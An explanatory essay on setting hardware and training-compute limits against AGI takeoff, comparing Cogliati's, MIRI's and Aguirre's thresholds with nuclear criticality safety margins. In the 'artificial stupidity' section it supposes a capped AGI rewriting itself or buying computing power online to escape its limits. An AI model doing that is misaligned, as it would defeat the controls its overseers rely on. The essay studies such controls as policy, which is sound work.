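# AGI takeoff theory and the safety margins of hardware limits

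## What a hardware limit on AI is and why its safety margin is so large

A hardware limit on AI caps the computing speed, memory, number of chips or total training operations that an AI project may use. Its advocates want to stop people from building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do, before anyone knows how to control one. Many of them worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass people, and about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training.

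Nobody knows where a hardware limit on AI should be set. Josh Cogliati (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, started from uranium safety. People can handle uranium safely because engineers use a discipline called nuclear criticality safety to work out how much can be kept in one place without starting a chain reaction. No such discipline exists for AI takeoff. Cogliati's attempt at a first step is one author's informal argument, published on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He wrote in it that he had "certainly made mistakes", and Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, described his calculations as back-of-the-envelope. They are still worth examining because he gave figures for both ends of the range.

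He wanted a function, AGIT(architecture, time, FLOP/s, memory), that is true if a computer with those resources could take off into an AGI and false if it could not. He doubted that anyone could find a total function, one with a value for every possible computer, but thought that even a partial function, with values for only some computers, could be useful.

A bigger computer can do whatever a smaller one of the same design can do. So if we know that AGIT is false for one machine, it is also false for every smaller machine of that design, and a government could set its limit there without knowing anything about larger machines. Knowing that AGIT is true for a machine likewise rules out every higher limit. Cogliati thought it highly likely that AGIT is false for a machine with 25,000 FLOP/s and 64 KiB of memory, however long it runs, and likely that it is true for a top-10 supercomputer of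 2023 that runs for a year.

### What the function counts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. As Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains, the total number of FLOP in a training run is the training time multiplied by the number of processor cores, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the time they spend doing the work. Utilisation can be low. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research organisation Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35% for the main part of training at two developers.

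A limit on speed alone therefore does not limit the total number of operations. A project with a tenth of the speed can do the same number by running ten times as long, which is why time is one of the function's inputs. Waiting helps less with memory, because a program that does not fit cannot run unless it can store its data elsewhere. Cogliati therefore counts a hard drive or floppy disk that the computer controls as extra, slow memory, but he does not worry about a cassette recorder whose buttons a human has to press.

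Architecture matters because the same rated speed can mean different things on different hardware. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas activity in the brain is sparse. Cogliati gives a more extreme example, a processor with a whole language model built into its circuits, which could probably do a lot with 64 KiB of memory.

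A hardware limit also depends on what the computing is used for. Training compute is used to make a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test research ideas. The amounts can differ enormously, and so can the limits based on them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC would be enough to run a human-level AGI, not to train it, after somebody had found the algorithm and spent a few years refining it. Most of the work that leads to a model also happens outside the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing for research and development in 2024, with only around a tenth of this going to the final training runs of models it released, and another $1.8 billion worth for inference. A limit that counted only final training runs would have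 missed most of OpenAI's computing.

### Five computers

Cogliati compared five machines: a 1980s home computer, a 1975 supercomputer, a cheap single-board computer, the machine that ran IBM's Watson question-answering program in 2011, and a supercomputer from the current top 10. Memory is in binary units, so a KiB is 1,024 bytes and a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes. The second-to-last column is calculated from his figures.

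| Machine | Speed | Memory | Speed relative to the Commodore 64 | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25 kiloFLOP/s | 64 KiB | 1 | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 160 megaFLOP/s | 8 MiB | 6,400 | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 13.5 gigaFLOP/s | 4 GiB | 540,000 | Unknown; thousands together probably dangerous |
| Watson | 80 teraFLOP/s | 16 TiB | 3.2 billion | Probably dangerous with current or near-term techniques |
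| Top-10 supercomputer | 60 petaFLOP/s | 1,000 TiB | 2.4 trillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The reasons differ in kind. Cogliati argued that the Commodore 64's memory is too small for fluent language or a useful simulation of the physical world. For the Cray-1, he relied mostly on experience. Such machines have existed for half a century, and desktop computers have matched them since the late 1990s, but nobody has made an AGI on one. He could not decide about the Raspberry Pi, which can run some language models. The top figure is three times a common estimate of what it would take to emulate a human brain.

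Cogliati's reason for calling Watson dangerous contains a mistake about training speed. Google trained LaMDA, a language model with 137 billion parameters that he judged close to an AGI, in 57.7 days on 1,024 chips, each with a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s. Cogliati took 123 teraFLOP/s to be the speed of the whole training run, which would mean that Watson could have done it in under a year. Watson would have needed well over a century. It did have ample memory to hold the finished model, which takes up about half a TiB at four bytes per parameter, so the argument might still work for running LaMDA on Watson, but not for training it.

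The safety margin is the ratio between the values at the two ends of the table. Sixty petaFLOP/s divided by 25 kiloFLOP/s is 2.4 trillion, or a little over 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cogliati calculated the margin only for speed. For memory, 1,000 TiB divided by 64 KiB is about 17 billion, or roughly 10 orders of magnitude. He granted that the margin might seem excessive and wrote that he did not know how to reduce it, but suggested that better theory of AGI takeoff might help.

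The safety margin of 2.4 trillion mostly reflects uncertainty about the dangerous threshold, the amount of hardware at which an uncontrollable AGI becomes possible. An engineer who gives a bridge a margin of three has a decent estimate of the load at which it fails, and keeps the load to a third of that. Cogliati has no estimate of the threshold, and measures from a level that he thinks is almost certainly past it. The Commodore 64 is 3.2 billion times slower than Watson and 540,000 times slower than the Raspberry Pi, so the margin would be much smaller if the threshold were at either of those speeds.

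The gap also depends heavily on how sure one wants to be. If "probably" is good enough at both ends, the gap runs from the Cray-1 to Watson, a factor of 500,000 in speed, which is under 6 orders of magnitude. Requiring near-certainty therefore accounts for more than half of the original 12 orders of magnitude.

Even the top entry in the table, the 60 petaFLOP/s supercomputer, is modest hardware by now. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, does about 990 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so roughly 60 of them match it. The comparison is inexact because supercomputer rankings use higher-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

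### Any program, or the programs people know how to write

The question "What hardware is safe?" can mean either what hardware would be safe no matter what program someone ran on it, or what hardware is safe given the algorithms people have now. These two questions have very different answers.

Cogliati illustrates the first with a science-fiction story. A probe finds a wrecked alien object in the solar system, apparently damaged on purpose. It contains plans for a series of computers, from a mechanical difference engine to a supercomputer with 100 teraFLOP/s and 16 terabytes, along with programs to run on them. The question is how powerful a computer humanity should let an unknown program have. Checking that the program is short would not help much, because Cogliati's guess is that 64 KiB of code has ample room for a program that trains and runs a transformer, the kind of neural network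 behind today's language models. The only protection left is to use a computer too weak to run anything dangerous, whoever wrote the software.

Fifty years without an AGI on a machine like the Cray-1 is decent evidence about the programs humans have thought of so far, but very little about what a much better programmer could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, thought a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought the best humans could do might be a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred years or perhaps a thousand. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim, and he doubted the first because he thought the 16 MB of memory that a 286 can address was too little for what an AGI has to know. Still, the two estimates illustrate how far the hardware threshold can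 move when only the programmer changes.

People have confused the two questions in practice. In a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati described the minimum hardware for AGI as a frontier across memory, speed, and input and output rather than a single number. A reader objected that such a threshold falls rapidly over time. Cogliati replied in the comments that he meant a physical constant, the least hardware that would suffice with any technology, and conceded that it might be impossible to determine. Both were right, but about different quantities. The minimum for any program never changes, so a limit safely below it would never need revision, but it may be so low that hardly anyone would accept a limit below it. The minimum for known algorithms is higher and easier to study, but it drops whenever somebody publishes a better algorithm.

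The choice also affects what a government has to police. If a computer is safe whatever program it runs, nobody needs to check what its owner does with it. A higher limit works only with some control over software. Cogliati accepted this in 2025 when he suggested allowing more powerful machines for people who accept licensing restrictions on what they run.

### What goes into the margin

The safety margin of 2.4 trillion is the ratio between an upper bound, the smallest machine we can confidently call dangerous, and a lower bound, the largest we can confidently call safe. Better evidence could move either bound, but only raising the lower one would let people have faster computers. If somebody showed that the Cray-1 is as safe as the Commodore 64, the margin would shrink by a factor of 6,400 and people could have computers 6,400 times faster. Showing that Watson is as dangerous as the supercomputer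 would shrink the margin by a factor of 750 without allowing anyone a faster computer.

That ratio doesn't account for other parts of the problem, including algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and when it doubles, half the computing gives the same result. A limit based on known algorithms therefore has to allow for every doubling that might happen while it is in force, and ten doublings would cut the computing needed by a factor of about a thousand.

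Self-improvement is harder to quantify. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes feedback loops in which AI builds better AI. One of these loops runs through software, so it might not need new chips. In that case, a system that was harmless when its owners switched it on could become dangerous on the same hardware. Cogliati's *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* lists whether AGI would quickly become ASI as an unknown.

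A related gap in the theory is much older than his posts. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) begins, "We do not know how AGI will scale with marginal hardware". This matters for takeoff because, if performance grows faster than hardware, whoever can run one human-level system can double its hardware and get something better than two humans. Cogliati assumed, without a theory to support it, that the same program would be about a million times smarter on Watson than on a Cray-1, which is close to the ratio of the machines' resources.

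Finally, people can join small computers into large ones. Cogliati considered a single Commodore 64 safe, but thought that enough of them in a network might achieve AGI. A legal limit on each machine must therefore be well below the level that is safe for a whole cluster, and he suspected that it must be lower by a further factor of at least a thousand. By his own figures, a thousand is too small. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis match Watson's speed, so a limit a thousand times below Watson would still permit the Raspberry Pi, and Cogliati wanted desktop computers to be substantially weaker than a Raspberry Pi.

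## The limits proposed so far and the reasons given for them

People who want a hardware limit have proposed capping three things: the hardware of a single AI system, the size of a cluster of chips, and the total number of operations in a training run. A cap on one system's hardware restricts how fast a finished AI can run and how much memory it can use. A cap on clusters restricts how much computing power anyone can gather in one place, whatever they use it for. A cap on training operations restricts which new models people can make, but leaves them free to run the models they already have.

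### Keeping one AI near human level

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recommend that developers keep an AGI at or below the ability of an average person, partly by giving it hardware no better than a human brain. They did not test any of their recommendations.

They put the brain's storage capacity at 10^15 bits at most, but thought that a safe AGI should have far less. They argued that with more than 10 Gb, it could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and have direct access to all human knowledge. They suggested something closer to 10 Mb, a figure they took from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether a machine could pass for human in a text conversation. The passage they quote supports this only weakly, since Turing wrote there that 10^7 binary digits of storage was practicable with the techniques of his day, and that he would be surprised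 if passing for human required more than 10^9.

They suggested capping the AI's speed at the most operations per second that a human brain performs, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17. This is faster than the 60-petaFLOP/s supercomputer that Cogliati considers almost certainly dangerous. Turing's memory figure of ten million bits is about 1.25 megabytes, less than the memory of a Cray-1. A "human-level" limit can therefore be near the bottom of Cogliati's table for memory but above the top of it for speed.

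Trazzi and Yampolskiy expected the tight memory limits to keep the AI from reaching such a speed. Its working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. They would also add artificial delays, for example when the AI processes a complex image, a task that takes a person up to 100 milliseconds.

They did not think that a cap on operations would be enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that it uses the best algorithms. An AGI with better algorithms could get more out of each operation, so it might think at human speed and still be much smarter than any human. Their design therefore also needs software that stops the AI from rewriting itself or buying computing power online. They admitted that this might be very difficult, and that it might be impossible to build a generally intelligent AI that works under such heavy constraints.

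### MIRI's example agreement

Scher and his co-authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their example agreement of November 2025 limits both clusters and training runs.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
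| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, in a monitored facility |

Post-training is further training of a model after the main run. The agreement also counts any new training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download some of these models, so a government cannot stop people from using them, but they think it can stop people from changing them much.

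A developer who wants to train a model in the monitored range has to submit the code, give officials supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an official whitelist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, had looser rules, under which 30 days without an answer from the international agency normally counted as approval.

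The limit of 16 H100s proposed by Scher and colleagues is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although it is twice the number that the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies called clearly safe. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A 2026 revision also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory.

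The limits on clusters and on training have to fit together, because the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could break the training limit by running it for long enough. Scher and colleagues worked out how long this would take. They assumed 8-bit precision, at which an H100 does about 1,980 teraFLOP/s (twice its 16-bit speed), and a utilisation of 50%:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

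10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

The same cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. If utilisation were between 15 and 35%, as Epoch AI assumed for two large developers, 10^24 FLOP would take roughly three to seven years. At 16-bit precision, those times would double. The paper adds that even 730 days would be unprecedentedly long for a training run, and that somebody might notice it. But it also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size. The two years are therefore useful mainly because they slow down cheating.

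### Why the ban starts at 10^24

The team would rather limit what an AI can do than the number of operations (FLOP) used to train it. But nobody can know a model's abilities until after training, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate FLOP before a run begins, and inspectors can check the total by monitoring the chips. A FLOP limit is also harder to cross by accident than a limit on abilities.

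None of this determines which number a government should choose. MIRI writes that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an ASI, or even an automated AI researcher. Companies forecast the performance of large models with scaling laws, which relate the computing used in training to a model's error on held-out data. To set a safety limit with these laws, somebody would first have to work out how that error relates to dangerous abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt had already stopped this progress.

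The team therefore describes its proposal as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train an ASI with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP will stay too little even if somebody secretly improves the algorithms afterwards.

The evidence for the first bet is mostly experience with existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10^24 for its successor DeepSeek-R1, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies publish too little about many other models for confident estimates, but MIRI describes its limit as far below the frontier models of late 2025, which it did not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

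Cogliati uses the same kind of evidence for the Cray-1, but his covers fifty years and MIRI's covers only a few. However, the developers in MIRI's evidence were trying hard to build capable AI, while most owners of late-1990s desktops were not.

One reason to set the limit below models that seem safe is that the best models may be close to something dangerous. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

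Another reason for the low limit is the delay before the agreement starts, which the team imagined would be one or two years. The team cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would by then do what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP did in late 2025. The limit is four or five times lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so most or all of this apparent margin would be gone before the agreement took effect.

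Where a limit should be set also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about jobs might want to stop every improvement on today's models, because even a small one could put people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent ASI and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes the dangerous level is above the best existing models. It still recommends staying below those models because it cannot say how far above them the danger starts.

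### Higher caps and existing laws

Anthony Aguirre, who also wants to prevent superintelligence, gives an example in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* with a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. His example also caps the speed of running an AI at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, and requires companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing, while MIRI would start monitoring clusters about 60 times smaller.

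Like MIRI's team, Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits as algorithms improve. The two proposals have much the same aim, but their training limits differ by three orders of magnitude. Without a better theory of takeoff, it is hard to say which is closer to the right level.

Existing laws also use training compute thresholds, but to classify models rather than ban them. A reader of MIRI's post on LessWrong pointed out that the European Union's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" category from 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. MIRI's proposed ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect in January 2027.

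These laws give developers of large models duties, such as managing risks and reporting incidents, but do not forbid them to train such models. A threshold for these duties can reasonably be much higher or lower than one for a ban, because the consequences of setting it wrongly are different. The same reader thought that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis. A member of the team agreed that this was partly true, and hoped that the post would help because it had focused on safety.

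### Why the agreement allows something faster than Watson

The revised agreement would leave unmonitored a cluster much faster than Watson, which Cogliati rated as probably dangerous. Sixteen H100s do about 16 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, some 200 times Watson's speed and about a quarter of the speed of the supercomputer he rated as almost certainly dangerous. The comparison is rough because the speeds are given at different precisions. Watson also had more memory, about 14 times the 1,280 GB that the agreement allows.

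This is partly because the authors are answering different questions. Cogliati asks whether an AGI could take off on a given machine, which includes running a model trained elsewhere. The agreement's limits apply to training. A cluster that needs two years to reach the training ban might still be fast enough to run a dangerous model, if one existed.

This is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains such a model. After that, a government would also have to control how people run AI, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they judged that running the existing models did not obviously do much to bring ASI closer. If that is no longer true, by their own reasoning their limits on training are not enough.

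Cogliati and MIRI also read the evidence differently. Cogliati's chip numbers for LaMDA imply that its training took at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the agreement would allow with approval. Cogliati thought LaMDA probably lacked only "better training and architecture" to be an AGI. Developers have since trained many models with several times as much computing, and none has become an uncontrollable AGI, so experience has so far favoured MIRI's higher limit on this point.

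The agreement tries to prevent improvements in training and architecture by banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research into more efficient AI chips, but allows work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing would not last without such restrictions. With steady progress, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. A single invention could also bring several years of progress at once, with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less computing from the start.

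They think such a ban is enforceable because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This would be a large intrusion into science. The ban would also have to work well, because the hardware limit depends on algorithms staying roughly where they were.

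In *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, Cogliati contrasts an engineering control, which keeps powerful computers from existing, with an administrative control, which keeps people from running AI programs on them. He wanted to stop production of powerful chips and get rid of existing ones. The agreement MIRI's team proposes would instead leave most AI chips in use, under supervision, so that people could keep using current AI.

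The drawback is that a government breaking the agreement would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with neither chips nor the industry that makes them might need a decade or more to build what an ASI requires. They chose the more permissive arrangement because they were optimistic that inspections, backed by the will to enforce the rules, could stop a rogue state in time.

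### Objections to counting FLOP

FLOP are an imperfect measure of risk, as MIRI acknowledges. A model with better data and algorithms can be more capable than one trained with more operations. The team answers that FLOP would track capability better under the agreement than they do now, because the research ban would slow the improvement of algorithms and, to some extent, of data. This is a fair reply, but it again makes the FLOP limit depend on the research ban.

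It is also much less clear how capability depends on the computing used after the main training run. Post-training can add abilities, and so can letting a model use more operations on each answer. The agreement limits post-training but not how long an existing model may run on each answer. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability from running longer, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

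The limits also depend on which operations count. If a company trains a large model and uses its output to train a small one, counting only the second run would greatly understate the computing used to produce the small model. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre would add the large model's training to the small one's total, along with the computing used for data preparation and fine-tuning. He would leave out failed attempts that people discarded on their own judgement. The agreement counts 8-bit operations either one for one or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total. MIRI concedes that a workable definition needs more technical work.

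Another reader of MIRI's LessWrong post objected that a safe limit might be impossible to enforce. The reader thought it possible that somebody could build an ASI with only 10^20 FLOP, which is about 27 hours of work for one H100. The reader argued that nobody could realistically police a limit that low, so governments should make plans that don't depend on policing it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a limit from safety considerations alone. If the dangerous threshold really is that low, a government with a better estimate of it would learn that its limit was too high but would still have no way to enforce a lower one.

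The team considered enforcement when it chose its numbers, but MIRI says enforcement was not a high priority for the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. Their plan is to stop algorithm research before an ordinary computer is enough for AGI, which helps only if nobody has already found the algorithm that makes this possible.

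## How nuclear criticality safety sets its margins

MIRI had to take a risk when it set its training limits because nobody can calculate how much computing is dangerous. Engineers who handle uranium can make that calculation for uranium and test it against experiments, so their methods show what a hardware limit might look like if it had a working theory behind it.

### The multiplication factor

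When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others leak out or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the rate at which fission produces neutrons divided by the rate at which the system loses them through absorption and leakage. Each generation of neutrons is therefore k times as large as the previous one.

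The neutron population shrinks when k is below 1 (subcritical), stays constant when k is exactly 1 (critical), and grows when k is above 1 (supercritical). Over a thousand generations, it shrinks by a factor of about 23,000 if k is 0.99 and grows by a factor of about 21,000 if k is 1.01. Each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second.

The value of k depends on shape and materials as well as mass. A sphere leaks fewer neutrons than a long cylinder of the same volume. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235, and a layer of water around the outside sends some escaping neutrons back. Boron and cadmium absorb neutrons. Because k combines all of these effects into one number, an engineer can use it to compare a tank of solution with a stack of metal parts.

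### From a calculated k to a limit

Engineers usually calculate k with a computer program that simulates the movement of neutrons. The program and the nuclear data it uses may both be slightly wrong, so a calculated k of 0.99 does not prove that a system is subcritical. Engineers have to find out how large the errors are, a process called validation. The American Nuclear Society's *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017) is a standard devoted to this process, and it adds detail to the society's general criticality safety standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1.

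Validation relies on experiments that brought a system to the critical point, where its true k is 1. The engineer models each experiment with the program, and the average difference between the calculated k and 1 is the bias. The best experiments for this purpose are benchmarks, which other specialists have reviewed and which come with enough detail for anyone qualified to model them consistently. An international handbook collects them.

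The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) gives the formula for the highest calculated k that an engineer may accept. This is the upper subcritical limit, or USL:

USL = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin − margin for extrapolation

The guide works through an example with 25 experiments on uranium. The program's results had a weighted average of 0.99983, so the bias was tiny, but they ranged from 0.9848 to 1.0128. To allow for this spread, the guide multiplies the combined uncertainty, 0.01056, by 2.292, a statistical factor for 25 experiments. A limit set that far below the average gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the program's results for critical systems would lie above it.

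| Step | Change in k | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | | 1.00000 |
| Bias | −0.00017 | 0.99983 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.02421 | 0.97562 |
| Administrative margin | −0.02000 | 0.95562 |
| Margin for extrapolation | −0.03000 | 0.92562 |

A design passes if its calculated k, plus twice the statistical uncertainty of that calculation, is below 0.92562. A tank with a calculated k of 0.920 and an uncertainty of 0.002 would pass, because the total is 0.924. With the same uncertainty and a calculated k of 0.925, it would fail, because the total is 0.929.

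To err on the side of caution, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not let engineers raise the limit to compensate for a program that seems to overestimate k. If the program's average k for critical systems is above 1, the engineer has to set the bias to zero.

Even this limit depends on some debatable choices. The factor of 2.292 assumes that the program's results follow a normal distribution. The 25 results pass the normality test with a score of 0.9182, where 0.918 is required. With a slightly different way of averaging, they score 0.9177 and fail. The guide's method for such data would lower the limit to 0.9097.

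### Allowing for unknown errors

Two-thirds of the gap between 1 and 0.92562 comes from the last two steps in the table, which are partly matters of judgement. The margin for extrapolation applies when a design differs from the experiments in an important way, such as containing a different uranium compound. An engineer can estimate this margin by changing one property at a time in the program and seeing how the results change. But the guide treats an extrapolation of even 5 to 10% beyond the experiments as large, and above 10% it recommends adding more experiments.

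The administrative margin is for errors that nobody has identified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had generally accepted a margin of 0.05 in k for typical plants that handle low-enriched uranium, according to staff guidance published with its *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006). Plants could argue for a smaller margin, but the agency set a minimum of 0.02 because physicists generally do not know the relevant nuclear data to better than 1 or 2%, and programmers had occasionally found mistakes in the codes that changed k by about as much.

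The agency does not accept a purely statistical argument for the size of the administrative margin. Statistics can describe the spread of existing results but cannot rule out an error that affects all of them. A plant can instead justify a smaller margin with experiments nearly identical to its own equipment, or with independent evidence that the equipment is subcritical. The second argument works only if the equipment has a fixed design. A finished fuel assembly qualifies because engineers have studied it extensively and it is unlikely to change shape, whereas a tank of solution usually does not qualify.

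A margin in k is also different from a margin in a physical quantity such as mass. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a vessel of dry uranium oxide powder, which may be far below k = 1 but become critical if water gets in. Natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1 and still be safe, because k can never exceed 1 there. So an engineer needs to know how far a system is from critical and what could plausibly make it critical.

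The margins discussed for AI are all in physical quantities, such as FLOP/s or training operations. Without an equivalent of k, nobody can say how much closer to takeoff a tenfold increase in hardware would bring a project.

### How much uranium is safe

The smallest mass of uranium-235 that can become critical in a water solution surrounded by water is about 0.8 kg, assuming the worst concentration and a spherical container. The corresponding limit in the American standard is 0.76 kg, only a few per cent lower. The limit can be this close because specialists have studied this simple case in detail, with experiments and calculations.

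However, the 0.76 kg limit allows only for errors in the science, not for a worker who weighs the uranium wrongly or puts in two batches instead of one. The plant has to add its own margin for such mistakes. The *Critical mass* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations uses a lower figure to divide responsibility between federal and state regulators. It counts up to 350 grams of uranium-235 as too little to form a critical mass, a margin of about 2.3. Two batches of 350 grams would still total less than 0.76 kg.

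Cogliati's margin of 2.4 trillion, applied to the same critical mass, would allow about a third of a nanogram of uranium-235, which would make a nuclear industry impossible.

The theory also shows when a stricter limit is unnecessary. For solid uranium-235 metal surrounded by water, with no water inside it, the limit is 20.1 kg, 26 times the limit for solutions. If uranium-235 makes up less than about 5% of the uranium and nothing slows the neutrons, no amount can become critical. A regulator who knew only that some arrangement of 0.8 kg was dangerous would have to apply the limit for solutions everywhere.

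### Approaching the critical point

Physicists can also find the critical point by experiment without first crossing it. They put a neutron source into a subcritical system and count the neutrons. Each source neutron produces k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

A subcritical system multiplies the neutrons from a source by 1/(1 − k), an effect called subcritical multiplication. The factor is 20 at k = 0.95 and 100 at k = 0.99, so the neutron count rises steeply near the critical point, which is a warning. But the inverse of the factor, 1 − k, is more useful because it falls to zero exactly at the critical point.

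Suppose the system multiplies the source by 5 when it contains 40 kg of material, and by 10 when it contains 45 kg. The inverses are 0.2 and 0.1. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 50 kg, so the system should become critical at about that mass. Real measurements do not lie exactly on a straight line, so the experimenters add material in smaller and smaller steps and redraw the line after each one.

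Enrico Fermi's team used this method in 1942 to build Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. The pile was made of layers of graphite blocks, many containing uranium, and cadmium rods controlled it by absorbing neutrons. The team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, predicted the layer at which it could become critical, and stopped building after the 57th layer. On 2 December they pulled out the last control rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step until the last, when it kept rising. They then put a rod back and the reaction stopped.

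At that moment k was only about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes. It grew this slowly because some of the neutrons from fission, less than 1%, appear only seconds or minutes later. Just above k = 1, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep growing. Above roughly 1.007, a uranium-235 reaction can grow without them, and far faster. Fermi therefore had a narrow range in which the reaction was growing but people still had time to stop it, and nobody knows whether AI takeoff has such a range.

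Monitoring the neutron count works well in a careful experiment, but conditions in an ordinary plant are rarely stable enough for a rising count to give useful warning before the system becomes critical. Plants have radiation alarms mainly so that people can get out quickly once an accident has begun.

### The accident at Wood River Junction

In July 1964, a plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, was recovering highly enriched uranium from scrap. It had accumulated a large amount of solvent containing a little uranium, which workers were extracting by shaking bottles of the solvent by hand. To save effort, they began doing the extraction in a stirred tank 45.7 cm across, which the plant had installed only for preparing sodium carbonate solution. The plant superintendent and one of the three shift supervisors did not know about the change.

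Workers had also been cleaning out blocked equipment, and had stored the very concentrated uranium solution from it in bottles 12.7 cm across that looked identical to the bottles of solvent. An operator apparently mistook one of them for solvent and poured it into the tank. The burst of radiation gave him an estimated dose of 10,000 rads, far more than anyone could survive, and he died 49 hours later. Two men who went in later to drain the tank also received significant doses, probably because the solution became critical again when they turned off the stirrer.

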